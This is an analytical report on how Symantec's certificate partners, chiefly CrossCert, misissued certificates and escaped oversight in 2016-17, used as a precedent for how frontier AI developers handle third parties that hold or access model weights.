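# Symantec's partner-issued certificates as a precedent for third-party access to frontier AI model weights

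## What do certificate authorities do, and what does it mean for a third party to hold model weights?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation whose signed certificates web browsers accept as proof that a server represents a particular domain, such as example.com. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank's website, it relies on a CA having checked, days or months earlier, who controls the domain. Symantec, a security company that was also a CA, let partner companies approve and issue certificates under its name. In 2017, after a series of failures came to light, the browser makers agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates. Developers of the most capable AI models now depend on outsiders too. Cloud companies run their models, business partners deploy them, and government bodies test them. Some of these outsiders hold the model's weights, which are files of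 numbers that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run.

### One certificate, from request to browser

A certificate is an electronic document that uses a digital signature to tie a public key to an identity. The website's server keeps the matching private key secret. A browser can use the public key to confirm that the server holds the private key, but it needs the certificate to identify whose server it is.

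Let's Encrypt, a CA run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issues certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* explains the procedure using a site at example.com. Software on the web server creates an account key pair and asks the CA for a challenge, such as placing a certain file at a certain address on the site. The CA then checks for the file, which only someone who controls the site should be able to put there.

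This check cannot run over an encrypted connection, so an attacker who diverts internet traffic could pose as the site. The CA therefore runs it from several places at once. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and software makers, sets common rules for this in its *Latest Baseline Requirements*. Since June 2026, a CA has needed at least four remote vantage points, all at least 500 km apart, and at most one may fail to confirm the result. The minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026.

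After the domain check, the server's software sends a signing request that contains the site's public key. It signs the request with the site's private key, to prove that it holds that key, and again with the account key that passed the challenge. The CA verifies both signatures. It must also check whether the domain's owner has published a record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. If these checks pass, the CA signs the certificate, returns it and submits it to public logs. The certificate lasts at most 200 days, a limit that will fall in steps to 47 days by March 2029.

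A CA signs sites' certificates with a less valuable key than its root key. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and signs with the keys of intermediate CAs, whose own certificates are signed by a root key. For example, a certificate from the intermediate YE1 chains by default through Root YE and ISRG Root X2 to ISRG Root X1. The server sends the browser its own certificate and the intermediate ones, and the browser checks each signature against the key in the next certificate up until it reaches a root it already trusts. A browser that doesn't trust Root YE can still accept the site if it trusts one of the older roots further up the chain. If the browser finds no trusted root, it shows the visitor a warning.

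The browser's cryptographic check proves only that the holder of a trusted key signed the certificate, not that anyone vetted the applicant first. A certificate that an employee approved without reading the request passes this check just as a fully vetted one does.

Certificates also differ in how much the CA has to check. For a domain-validated certificate, the CA only has to check that the applicant controls the domain. An organisation-validated certificate also names a company or other body, so the CA must confirm the name and address through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone like a lawyer or accountant. It must then contact the organisation, using details that did not come from the applicant, to make sure the request is genuine. Extended-validation (EV) certificates follow stricter rules, the CA/Browser Forum's EV Guidelines, and browsers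 may display the organisation's name in a special way to tell users who is behind a site. The higher grades don't provide stronger encryption, but they require staff to check documents and make telephone calls, and a CA may well want to give that work to a partner that knows the local language and company registers.

### Checking, triggering, signing

"Delegation" can mean three different things here. The most limited is letting a third party check applicants. In the Forum's definition, a registration authority (RA) identifies and authenticates applicants but does not sign or issue certificates. It reports its findings to the CA, which decides whether to issue one. The current Baseline Requirements allow a CA to delegate checks on organisations but not the check of domain control. A company may also act as an "enterprise RA" and approve requests from its own people, if the CA confirms that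 the requested domains fall within those it has already verified as the company's. Some CAs, such as ISRG, give no validation work to outside RAs.

An RA has much more power when its approval triggers issuance, because the CA's system then signs the certificate without anyone at the CA looking at the request. The RA decides what the CA's key signs without ever holding the key. The Forum's definition of an RA does not cover this power, but the root store policy of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, does. It requires multi-factor authentication on accounts "capable of directly causing certificate issuance", or else technical controls that restrict those accounts to domains approved in advance. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, Symantec's four RA partners had this power even for EV certificates, for which they lacked the proper audits.

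A CA can go further and let an outside company hold a signing key. The CA signs a certificate for a subordinate CA, and the company keeps the matching private key on its own premises. The company can then issue certificates by itself, and browsers will accept them. Symantec had such an arrangement with the bank UniCredit. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* calls this an "externally-operated CA" and defines it by who possesses or controls the key. A CA can limit the risk by writing constraints into the subordinate's certificate so that it works only for listed domains. Without such constraints, Mozilla requires notice before an outsider gets control, and the procedure in its *CA/External Sub CAs* includes a three-week public discussion. One such discussion, on the *dev security policy* mailing list, concerned the Japanese domain registry JPRS, which wanted to operate a subordinate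 CA under the root of the Japanese company SECOM.

These arrangements differ in how much the CA can do when something goes wrong. If the CA delegates only checking, it can still read the file before it signs. If a partner can trigger issuance, the CA reviews the file afterwards, if at all, but its own systems still record every certificate and it can shut the partner's account. If an outside organization holds its own signing key, it issues certificates on its own machines, so the CA's systems don't record them. The CA can revoke that organization's subordinate certificate, but this also invalidates the certificates that were issued properly.

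A CA that gives up control to another party remains just as responsible. The Forum makes a root CA responsible for its subordinate's compliance and liabilities "as if the Root CA were the Subordinate CA". Google likewise holds the CAs in its program responsible for their subordinate CAs and for any third parties to whom they delegate work.

### How others supervise a CA

Browser and operating system makers decide which roots their software trusts through bodies called root programs. These programs have wide discretion. Mozilla, for example, may remove a certificate at any time and for any reason. A program distrusts a CA when it decides that its software will stop accepting the CA's certificates, and this can happen gradually. In July 2026, according to an incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, Chrome's root program notified the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that several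 subordinate certificates broke a rule on single-purpose hierarchies. Chrome set a cut-off at the end of September. Under Google's policy, certificates issued before such a date keep working until they expire, while later ones fail.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body, sets the Baseline Requirements but cannot enforce them. CAs must comply because root programs make compliance a condition of staying on their lists of trusted CAs. A certificate is misissued if issuing it breaches the requirements or the CA's own published practices, even if no attacker is involved. Mozilla's definition covers any certificate with information that the CA did not properly validate, even if the information is true.

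**WebTrust audits.** Root programs rely heavily on outside auditors. In a WebTrust audit, a licensed accountant examines a CA against published criteria for a stated period of up to a year, and the CA must publish the report within three months of the period's end. (CAs may use a European scheme instead.) If the CA failed to meet some of the criteria, the auditor names them in the opinion, and the audit is called qualified. An outside RA, which the Forum calls a "delegated third party", is by definition beyond the scope of the CA's own audit, so the CA must obtain a separate report on it and must stop delegating the work to it if the auditor finds that it does not comply. Unless the RA's annual audit meets the full criteria, the CA's staff must also re-examine at least three per cent of the certificates that the RA verified, every quarter. Mozilla acknowledges in *Improving Transparency and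 Assurance in the Web PKI* that the usual reports offer "only limited visibility" into the controls and tests behind the auditor's conclusions. It will require a fuller report for audit periods that start from July 2027.

CAs submit certificates to public Certificate Transparency logs, which anyone can search and from which nothing can be deleted. A company can therefore find certificates for its domain that it never requested. A CA often logs a preliminary version, the precertificate, before it issues the final one. Mozilla treats that entry as a binding intent to issue, so a CA cannot excuse a faulty precertificate by saying it never issued the final certificate. The logs don't record what checks were done before a certificate was issued, so someone who notices an odd company name cannot tell from the logs whether anyone called the company.

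**Revocation.** A CA can cancel a certificate before it expires by adding it to a published list that browsers can check. It must do so within 24 hours if the site's private key has leaked or the domain check proves unreliable, and within five days for most other faults. For a subordinate CA's certificate, the limit is seven days. The Forum recommends that software check these lists but does not require it, so the effect depends partly on browser makers. Revocation and distrust both rely on the fact that a certificate is useless to its holder unless someone else's software accepts it again at each visit.

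### Model weights, custody and access

A copied AI model has no such dependence. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) describes them as the parameters that encode an AI's "core intelligence". They are stored in files, whereas a developer's research know-how is spread over code, messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such know-how generally does not exist as a single digital object that someone could steal.

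Anyone who has a model's weights, suitable hardware and the software to run them can use the model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worries that a thief could run a stolen model on outside machines, away from Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards, for as long as a harmful project takes. Further training would probably make it easy to remove any safeguards left in the model itself.

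Nobody can recall such a copy. The original stays in place, so the owner may not even learn of the theft, as SecurityWeek notes. An owner who does learn of it cannot disable the copy by publishing a revocation list or asking browser makers to reject it, because the copy runs whether or not anyone else accepts it. A contract can oblige a partner to delete its files, and a court can order a known holder to do the same, but the owner still cannot tell whether other copies exist. Much of the defence therefore has to come before the weights are copied. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and relies on the weights' size to slow a thief down. A hypothetical one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to pass through a channel that carries one megabyte per second, which leaves time to notice the theft.

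"Third-party access" to a model can mean weight custody, privileged model access, or both, and the two carry different risks. Weight custody means storing or running the weights on machines that the third party controls. A cloud company that serves a developer's model from its own data centres has custody, even if its contract bars every employee from opening the files. Privileged model access means using a model before its release or with some safeguards reduced, and does not require possessing the weights. A government tester who sends questions to an unreleased model on the developer's servers has privileged access but not custody.

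Anthropic's 2025 document treats custody of the weights and privileged access to the model separately. Partners whose environments host the weights must have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and approval by more than one person. Vetted users with a legitimate need, for example in dual-use science, can get exemptions from some of the filters that block dangerous material. Anthropic monitors these users and can switch the filters back on, which stops further use of the exemption but does not erase what a user has already learned from the model. When a partner holds the weights, the developer can end the contract but still depends on the partner to delete the files and to have kept them safe until then.

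A Symantec certificate carried Symantec's name even when a partner had done the checking. Similarly, a developer's assurance that its model weights are secure also covers machines run by other companies. In both cases, an organisation vouches for security that partly depends on others, and the people relying on that assurance usually cannot see which work the organisation did itself and which its partners did.

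## How did Symantec's partners come to issue certificates, and what did they get wrong?

Symantec inherited its partners when it bought VeriSign's certificate business in August 2010. They were local companies that vetted applicants and issued certificates for VeriSign. Over the next few years, Symantec stopped most of them from issuing website certificates. New rules called the Baseline Requirements were coming into force, and Symantec explained in *Issue T*, a statement it posted to Mozilla's mailing list in 2017, that only partners with enough business justified the extra cost of meeting them. After February 2014, the four remaining partners were CrossCert in South Korea and Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur in Latin America.

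Symantec kept these four partners because they spoke the local language, understood local business requirements and had staff there. They were also resellers, so they stood to gain from sales to the customers they vetted. They paid Symantec for the certificates they sold, but not for the right to vet applicants.

### Who checked, who approved and whose key signed

Suppose a Korean company ordered a certificate through CrossCert. CrossCert's staff had to confirm the company's identity and its control of the domain, and telephone the company to verify the order. One of them then approved the request. Symantec's software, running on Symantec's machines, generated a serial number and signed the certificate with the key of one of Symantec's intermediate certificate authorities. In its first disclosure about CrossCert, Symantec (2017) said its staff took no part in the validation because CrossCert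 was an audited registration authority.

Symantec later listed for Mozilla which parts of a certificate a partner could control. Partners could fill in the organisation's name, department, town, state and country, and could change how long the certificate lasted, up to the permitted maximum. They could not control the serial number, the signature algorithm or the purposes the key could serve. They also could not edit the domain names in an individual certificate, but they could correct errors in the names when a business customer asked to add domains to its account.

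With such accounts, one careless check by a partner could affect many certificates. Once a partner had vetted a business and its domains, the business could obtain further certificates for those domains through its account, and the rules of the time let a CA rely on the original check for up to 39 months. By April 2017, every active certificate that Symantec attributed to the four partners came from such an account.

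Nothing in a certificate showed which partner had approved it. When an outside company runs its own subordinate CA, that CA's name appears in each certificate as the issuer. CrossCert had no subordinate CA and issued from five of Symantec's, under names such as "Symantec Class 3 Secure Server CA - G4". Symantec (2017) said that software could not identify CrossCert's certificates by their contents. The best clue was the country code for Korea, but Symantec processed some Korean orders itself, and CrossCert had issued certificates with other country codes, which Mozilla regards as a breach of CrossCert's published practices. A browser maker would have needed a list from Symantec to block CrossCert's certificates while still accepting the rest.

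### The flags that partners could clear

Symantec's software screened every request, and partners could not override some of its checks. It blocked any certificate with too short a key, too long a lifetime or the outdated SHA-1 algorithm, and it repeated these checks on every certificate the day after it was issued. The checks covered only a certificate's technical form, so one with an invented company name could pass.

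The software also searched requests for risky words, including well-known brands and phrases common in scam domains. The list included "test" because Symantec had added a screen for likely test certificates after admitting in 2015 that its own employees had issued them for other companies' domains, including Google's. It also retrained its own staff, but not its partners. Symantec argued that partners did not need training about a problem with an internal tool they could not use.

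Symantec's word search blocked certificate requests that contained a risky word until someone cleared the flag. People had to be able to clear flags because the search also caught harmless names. Symantec gave the example of flatestimate.com, which contains the letters "test". The company set the search to be cautious, and its staff and partners cleared most of the flags after checking them manually.

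When an order came through a partner, however, the partner's own staff cleared any flags. CrossCert's ordinary staff needed their management's approval to override one, but not Symantec's. Symantec's systems logged the overrides, but nobody at Symantec reviewed the logs. When asked whether it reviewed them even occasionally, Symantec said that it did not but intended to start. It declined a request to publish details of every certificate issued after an override, because outsiders might work out which words triggered the screen, though it was open to sharing some under a confidentiality agreement. The public therefore never learned how often the three other partners had cleared flags, or why.

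### Ayer's search and the 127 certificates

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate management service SSLMate, reported that he had searched the Certificate Transparency logs and found roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. Their subject details contained "test" or "example". Some were for example.com, whose owner confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorised them, as SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates* reported.

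Ayer attributed 108 bad certificates to Symantec. Nine covered at least one domain that nobody had validated (15 domains in all), and the other 99 carried an unvalidated company name, according to SearchSecurity's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*. The nine are more worrying because such a certificate could help someone pose as the site. A certificate that wrongly gives the company's name as "test" doesn't help an impostor if the applicant controls the domain.

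Symantec disabled CrossCert's issuing power that evening and took over its pending orders. The next morning, it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. In its first public comments, Symantec pointed out that one of its audited partners had issued the certificates. Ayer objected, telling SearchSecurity, "If a CA outsources domain control validation, they outsource their reputation."

A week later Symantec confirmed 127 certificates, all from CrossCert, and sorted them into six categories. The explanations in the last column are CrossCert's.

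| Category | Number | Issued | What was wrong on its face | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 July 2016 | example.com, with test1.com and testexample.com as further names | CrossCert's own testing |
| B | 6 | October to December 2016 | "test" in the domain name | CrossCert's own testing |
| C | 21 | January 2010 to May 2012 | Organisation given as "test" | Customers' testing |
| D | 93 | October 2016 to January 2017 | Organisation given as "test" | Trial service for customers |
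| E | 2 | 24 October 2016 | Organisation given as "test", "crosscert" in the domain name | CrossCert's own testing |
| F | 1 | 28 October 2016 | dev119money.com, an unregistered domain | Trial service for customers |

The total is higher than Ayer's because it includes the 21 old certificates in category C, which had all expired or been revoked years before. For the period since July 2016, the two counts are nearly equal, at 106 and 108.

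Most of the 127 came from a service that CrossCert started in 2016. It let customers use a trial certificate to check whether their users' devices accepted Symantec's roots before buying certificates in their own names. CrossCert put "test" in place of the company's name so that customers could easily identify the trial certificates when they asked for revocation. It never consulted Symantec about the service. In the category F certificate, someone had also left out the dot between "dev" and the existing domain 119money.com, which produced a different domain that nobody had registered. A proper domain check would have caught this error.

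CrossCert's staff almost certainly knew the rules. They had completed Symantec's annual training, which taught that every certificate needs full validation, and had passed exams on it. The software flagged 103 of the 106 recent certificates, and CrossCert's management overrode the flag every time. The other three, all in category A, contained "example" but not "test", so the software did not flag them. CrossCert had not properly verified those either. A reviewer at Symantec would have had to find the 103 overrides among a great many legitimate ones, but a certificate for an organisation called "test" looks quite different from one for flatestimate.com, which contains those letters only by chance.

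### Missing telephone records and unauthorised EV certificates

Ayer found these certificates because they contained a telltale word. If a certificate carried a plausible company name, no one could tell from the logs whether checks had been skipped, so Symantec had to find out whether the problem was confined to testing. Its auditor, KPMG, scanned CrossCert's certificates and flagged 12 as suspicious. Symantec's investigation of these led to more revocations. Symantec also asked CrossCert for the paperwork behind its certificates.

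CrossCert had not fully logged the telephone calls that its staff were supposed to make as part of validation. Symantec described this as a record-keeping problem, and the missing records do not prove that nobody called, but without them Mozilla could not confirm that CrossCert had done the validation correctly. One questioner reasoned that if CrossCert could not produce documents for six certificates that looked ordinary apart from the word "test", many or even all of its other certificates might lack documents too. Symantec confirmed the deficiencies and promised to revalidate all of CrossCert's active certificates.

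The investigation also revealed that three of the partners had earlier used their unaudited power to issue EV certificates, although Symantec normally did the EV checks itself. Symantec (2017) gave Mozilla the details in May. Between January 2014 and February 2015, Certsuperior had vetted one organisation, which received three certificates, and Certisur had vetted two, which received 24 between them. Symantec maintained that these checks had met the EV rules, and its own staff had repeated them by March 2016. CrossCert broke the rules with its one EV certificate, which it issued in December 2014 to help a customer find out why connections were failing.

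These numbers are small, and Symantec never stated outright that the partners lacked permission. Mozilla inferred it from the missing audits and from how rarely the partners had issued EV certificates. Its main complaint was that Symantec had left the partners able to issue them and, after discovering that they had, apparently neither blocked them by technical means nor reported the certificates to Mozilla as misissued.

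### Why "127" and "30,000" count different things

On 23 March 2017 Google's Chrome team proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec's existing certificates in stages. Google wrote that the initial set of 127 certificates "has expanded to include at least 30,000". Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading. In a statement quoted in SearchSecurity's *Google considers options on Symantec certificate authority 'failures'*, it said that it had misissued 127 certificates, "not 30,000", and that they had done consumers no harm. Bernoff's *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces the whole statement, in which Symantec also complained that Google had singled it out over an event that involved several CAs. Ayer's list did include certificates from other CAs.

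Google did not explain in its post where the larger figure came from. Readers asked in the replies whether the four partners had issued all 30,000 certificates, and what exactly was wrong with them. A likely source is Symantec's correspondence. Some weeks earlier, Symantec had told Mozilla that it would recheck about 11,600 active certificates from CrossCert and about 20,000 from the other three partners, and had referred to "all 30,000+ certificates". In April, Symantec gave exact numbers, which total 31,489.

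The 31,489 certificates were those active in April that relied on a partner's validation. The 127 were certificates with a visible fault, most of which had already expired or been revoked when Ayer found them. Symantec revoked the last of the 127 on 20 January, so the two groups don't overlap, although Google's word "expanded" suggests that one grew into the other.

Google and Symantec counted the affected certificates differently because they disagreed about how to treat a certificate when nobody could vouch for the checks behind it. Symantec counted only certificates in which someone had found a specific error. Google reasoned that Symantec had let at least four outside parties cause its systems to issue certificates without adequate supervision, and that the resulting lack of assurance affected every certificate those partners had approved. Mozilla's broad definition of misissuance, which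 can cover even accurate certificates, gives Google's view some support.

Neither 30,000 nor 127 is a good estimate of how many certificates the partners failed to validate properly. Google had not shown that the partners skipped the checks for 30,000 certificates, and one of them, Certisign, turned out to have a fairly clean record. Symantec found its 127 by searching for two words, which could not reveal every kind of fault.

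### What the revalidation found

Symantec rechecked each of CrossCert's certificates as if it were a new application, ignoring CrossCert's earlier work. For the other three partners, it reviewed the files they had kept and repeated the validation only where it found a file deficient. Its software also connected to the servers named in each certificate to check whether that certificate was installed there. If it was, whoever ran the server was evidently using the certificate, which is decent evidence about the domain but little evidence that the company's name is right.

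The results that Symantec reported in April 2017 were interim ones:

| Partner | Active certificates | Rechecked so far | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 | 5.3% |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 | 0.4% |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 | 0.8% |
| All four | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 | 2.1% |

(The numbers rechecked are the sums of Symantec's counts of certificates with and without errors. Symantec wrote that it had reviewed 64 per cent of Certisur's certificates, but its own counts come to 53 per cent.)

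The errors included misspelled company names and certificates whose contents Symantec did not have enough documents to support. Some certificates gave an imprecise location because Mexico's capital had changed its official name from Distrito Federal to Ciudad de México, which may account for part of Certsuperior's high rate. Symantec revoked the faulty certificates within 24 hours. It did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 474 had spelling mistakes and how many lacked proper evidence.

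These results mostly support Symantec's view of the practical danger. About 98 per cent of the rechecked certificates passed, and none of the kinds of error that Symantec listed involved an impostor obtaining a certificate for someone else's site. But the results cast doubt on its figure of 127, because the recheck had already found almost four times as many faulty certificates with a quarter of the work still to do. Symantec had also written that there was "no evidence of any problems" with the certificates that the three other partners had issued, but it later found errors in one in 19 of those from Certsuperior, one of the three.

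How much a pass proves depends on how the certificates were reviewed. Mozilla objected that the review of the three other partners relied on those partners' own logs, which might be unreliable given the state of some of their audits. Symantec replied that it had completely revalidated CrossCert's certificates without using previous work, which was true but did not address Mozilla's objection about the other three. Even for CrossCert, a successful recheck in 2017 showed only that the details in a certificate were correct at that time, not that CrossCert had checked them before issuing it.

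Symantec could have avoided these doubts by revoking every certificate the partners had approved. Mozilla noted that it had not, despite the revocation rules in the Baseline Requirements. Symantec replied that mass revocation would disrupt the organisations that relied on the certificates, and that a CA should reserve it for clear security risks. This was not an unreasonable position, since revocation would have affected tens of thousands of working websites, most of them probably legitimate. But it left browser users relying on the partners' checks while Symantec worked through the files.

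### The end of the programme

On 12 February 2017, more than a month before Google published its proposal, Symantec announced that it would close the programme. It cited CrossCert's failure to follow procedures, the resulting misissuance, and outside audits that needed far more oversight than it had expected. Symantec later also cited partners' failure to update their published practices every year, as their agreements required.

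Mozilla called the response swift and comprehensive, but a participant in the mailing-list discussion pointed out that Symantec had taken about three weeks to decide. Carrying out the decision took longer. CrossCert did its last validation on 19 January, but Certsuperior continued until 4 April, Certisign until 11 April and Certisur until 14 April, two months after the announcement. Symantec also disclosed that six former partners, which had lost their role between 2012 and 2014, still had a total of 340 active certificates. Symantec had no audits for any of the six.

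Symantec hired Korean-speaking staff to do CrossCert's former work, and CrossCert could stay on only as a reseller. Symantec offered the other three partners a smaller role as "processing agents", who would collect documents and telephone the applicant but leave the decision to Symantec.

In January Symantec had promised to examine why it had not detected CrossCert's behaviour before an outsider reported it. When asked for a timetable, Symantec replied that it was suspending any further investigation because it was ending the programme and checking the validation of all active certificates.

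## Why did Symantec's oversight not catch the failures?

Symantec said in its defence that it had trained its partners and that independent auditors had examined them but missed the problems. In its 2017 statement on CrossCert, Symantec listed the annual exams, step-by-step procedures and screening software it had given the partners, along with the WebTrust audits it collected from them. Most of these measures were meant to guide partners' work. When someone on Mozilla's mailing list asked whether Symantec had used anything besides the audits to check that partners vetted applicants, Symantec replied that it had relied on the audits.

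This defence is partly right. Ernst & Young's Korean firm audited CrossCert for the year from July 2015 to June 2016 and gave it a clean report. No audit of that year could have found CrossCert's 127 test certificates, because CrossCert issued 21 of them years before the period and the other 106 after it, starting two weeks after it ended. The timing is a weaker excuse for overlooking CrossCert's incomplete telephone records, which Symantec itself gave as a reason to doubt Ernst & Young's work.

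### What the rules excused

Symantec could also point to an exemption in the Baseline Requirements. The April 2015 version already excused a CA from the quarterly three per cent samples of a partner's certificates if the partner's own annual audit met the CA/Browser Forum's criteria.

Because of the exemption, Symantec probably missed its best chance of finding the 106 test certificates. If its staff had rechecked a random three per cent of the certificates CrossCert approved between July 2016 and January 2017, they would have had about a 96 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 106 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁶). The chance would have been somewhat lower in practice, because quarterly samples would have missed the most recent certificates. A reviewer who drew one of the 106 would very likely have noticed that the company was called "test".

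Symantec learned only during its investigation that Ernst & Young had sampled 25 certificates for the whole year. Symantec's later recheck found errors in 2.4 per cent of CrossCert's certificates. At that rate, a random sample of 25 has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty certificate.

The exemption covered only the quarterly samples. In the same passage, the CA/Browser Forum required a CA to review every outside partner's practices and internally audit each partner's compliance once a year, even if the partner had its own auditor. A CA also had to verify that a partner kept proper records, including the date, time, telephone number and people spoken to for each verification call. CrossCert's records were deficient in this respect.

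Symantec has not described any internal audit of this kind. It did review monthly which partner employees had access to its systems. When a questioner asked whether Symantec had first requested CrossCert's validation records during the 2017 investigation, Symantec answered that CrossCert had to make them available to its auditor. Another questioner asked whether it was fair to conclude that Symantec had never sampled its partners' work. Symantec replied that it was an active participant in the Forum and took the requirements very seriously.

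### Four partners and their auditors

To rely on audits alone, Symantec needed to read them closely. The reports from all four partners had defects, and a reviewer could have found most of them without a site visit.

Ernst & Young's audit report on CrossCert named three Symantec CAs from which CrossCert could issue certificates. A participant in the mailing-list discussion compared these with the issuers of 114 test certificates and found that 15 came from two other CAs, under Symantec's GeoTrust and Thawte brands. Ernst & Young first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed all its issuing CAs. It later said that CrossCert had disclosed them but had limited which ones could be sampled, for budgetary reasons. According to Symantec, Ernst & Young knew of this limit and did not mention it in the report.

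The cut in audit coverage explains little of the failure, since the other 99 certificates came from a CA that the report did cover. It is better evidence of how Symantec read audits. Symantec had authorised CrossCert to use all these CAs and could have compared the report with its own records, but it did not notice the mismatch until early 2017. It then stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Korean firm.

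Certsuperior, Symantec's Mexican partner, began validating website certificates in 2012. For its first few years it used the auditor SMART IT, which had no WebTrust licence. SMART IT's *Auditor's Report* of November 2015 lists no deficiencies. It describes the firm's tests but gives no opinion on whether Certsuperior met the audit criteria. SMART IT also used version 1.1 of those criteria, which was out of date for any audit period starting after 1 July 2014. Certsuperior's director of sales signed the management statement that came with the report.

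Symantec's compliance staff discovered in 2016 that SMART IT was unlicensed and made Certsuperior hire Deloitte. Deloitte found that Certsuperior's published practice statement was illegible and that people without a trusted role could access validation requests. The network, which Mozilla called "an insecure mess", did not separate the machines used for validation from the rest. Certsuperior had scanned only its public website for weaknesses, had done so too rarely, and had used people who lacked technical skill and independence.

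Under the Forum's rules, a CA had to stop delegating to a partner if the auditor's opinion was that the partner did not comply. Symantec instead gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the faults and then prove it with a second audit. Deloitte's report seems to be the kind the rule was meant for, although a qualified opinion, which finds compliance except in certain respects, arguably falls short of an opinion that a partner "does not comply".

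Certsuperior passed the second audit, a point-in-time audit that examined whether controls were in place on a particular date. It could not establish whether Certsuperior had properly vetted earlier applicants, and nobody rechecked the certificates issued to those applicants until Symantec closed the partner programme in 2017. Symantec argued that the auditor, Deloitte, would have examined certificate issuance as a normal part of its work and had reported no problems with it. A questioner asked how Deloitte could tell whether Certsuperior was following a practice statement that Deloitte could not read. Symantec answered that the document's legibility had not affected its interpretation of the audit.

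A licensed auditor gave Certisur, the Argentine partner, clean reports every year, but only for the general audit, called WebTrust for CAs. A separate audit, which tests compliance with the Baseline Requirements, became necessary for periods beginning in January 2013. According to Symantec, Certisur had never provided one. CrossCert had also lacked one until its 2015–16 audit.

Certisign, the Brazilian partner, had the best record. Mozilla found that its audits appeared to be in order, apart from an overdue 2016 report. But two months earlier, Symantec had complained that Ernst & Young's Brazilian firm sent a letter with one audit period in its introduction and a different one in its conclusion. Symantec had to ask several times for a correction, which then showed that the auditor had used outdated criteria for 2015. Symantec decided to stop accepting audits from this firm also.

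These defects also weaken Symantec's claim to the sampling exemption. The Forum required a licensed auditor for a WebTrust audit, so Certsuperior's reports before 2016 did not count. It was less clear whether Certisur's and CrossCert's audits counted, because the Forum's list of accepted schemes named only the general WebTrust audit. But Symantec agreed that its partners should have had a Baseline Requirements audit for every period they operated. By that standard, Symantec should have been sampling Certisur's certificates all along, Certsuperior's until 2016 and CrossCert's until at least mid-2015.

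Mozilla concluded that it was "a matter of luck" that the other partners had not repeated what happened at CrossCert. That may be unfair to Certisign, which had the lowest error rate when Symantec rechecked the certificates. Before that recheck, though, Symantec had little evidence to counter Mozilla's conclusion.

### Why a partner's bad audit left Symantec's own untouched

Mozilla and the other root programs mainly read KPMG's audits of Symantec itself. Those audits did not show what Deloitte had found at Certsuperior. Mozilla remarked that even a qualified audit of a partner did not lead to a qualification in Symantec's own.

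KPMG did not test the partners' work, because an outside partner is beyond the scope of a CA's own audit. According to Symantec, KPMG looked at whether Symantec had received the partners' reports, whether these followed on from the previous period, what opinions they contained, and how Symantec planned to address any problems. Symantec had received Deloitte's report on Certsuperior and had a plan to address the problems, so it satisfied these checks.

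This also explains why Symantec did not tell Mozilla about the report. Symantec said its own audit would have shown any failure by Certsuperior to fix the problems, and Mozilla would have learned of it then. Meanwhile, browser users were relying on a partner whose validation system was open to people who should not have had access, and the root programs had no chance to decide whether 90 days was acceptable.

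A missing report was more likely to affect Symantec's audit than a bad one. KPMG qualified its audit of the GeoTrust roots for the year to November 2015 because Symantec had no reports for two outside companies that ran subordinate CAs, and an unacceptable kind of report for a third. By the same logic, the missing Baseline Requirements audits of Certisur and CrossCert should have counted against Symantec. Symantec admitted that neither it nor KPMG had noticed that some of the required audits were missing.

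### GeoRoot and the case of UniCredit

The companies in that GeoTrust audit belonged to a separate programme, GeoRoot. Its customers had more power than the four partners because each ran a subordinate CA on its own premises. Symantec's *Issue V*, a statement about these audits, identifies the five customers as Intel, Aetna, UniCredit, Google and Apple. Google and Apple submitted proper audits. Intel was using its CA only to publish revocation lists, and Mozilla and Microsoft had agreed that it did not need an audit. The difficult cases were Aetna, an American health insurer, and UniCredit, an Italian bank.

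UniCredit kept issuing certificates that broke the Baseline Requirements. Some lacked the field that lists the domains a certificate covers, and others lacked the address where a browser can check whether the certificate is still valid. UniCredit's own practice statement wrongly treated the domain field as optional, so these were not slips by individual employees. UniCredit's subordinate certificate did not limit the bank to issuing certificates for its own domains, so browsers would have accepted a UniCredit certificate for any site.

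Mozilla pieced together how Symantec responded:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Symantec tells Mozilla that it has disclosed all its intermediate CAs and their audits, which is untrue of UniCredit |
| Spring 2016 | Symantec has UniCredit correct the faults and replace certificates, but UniCredit still has no proper audit |
| July 2016 | Symantec receives an assessment that does not meet WebTrust standards and gives notice that it will end the arrangement |
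| September 2016 | Symantec informs the browser makers that two partners, which it does not name, will stop issuing |
| October 2016 | UniCredit issues another certificate, in breach of the wind-down terms |
| 18 October 2016 | Symantec revokes UniCredit's subordinate CA |

The Forum gave a CA seven days to revoke a subordinate CA once it knew the subordinate had not complied with the rules. Symantec took months, and acted only after UniCredit had broken the terms of its departure. Symantec had planned to leave UniCredit's subordinate CA in place until the end of November so that UniCredit could keep publishing revocation lists while it moved to a service run by Symantec. Mozilla pointed out that the rules allowed such a delay only if Symantec itself took over the revocation lists, which it had not done.

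Symantec explained that it could not take them over because it did not have UniCredit's private key. This was a real difficulty, because Symantec could not switch off UniCredit's accounts, as it later did with CrossCert's. It could either revoke the subordinate CA, and with it every certificate UniCredit had issued, or ask UniCredit to stop and hope that it did. Symantec said it wanted to minimise disruption to a customer. Aetna did keep to the same kind of agreement, and Symantec revoked Aetna's CA on schedule on 30 November.

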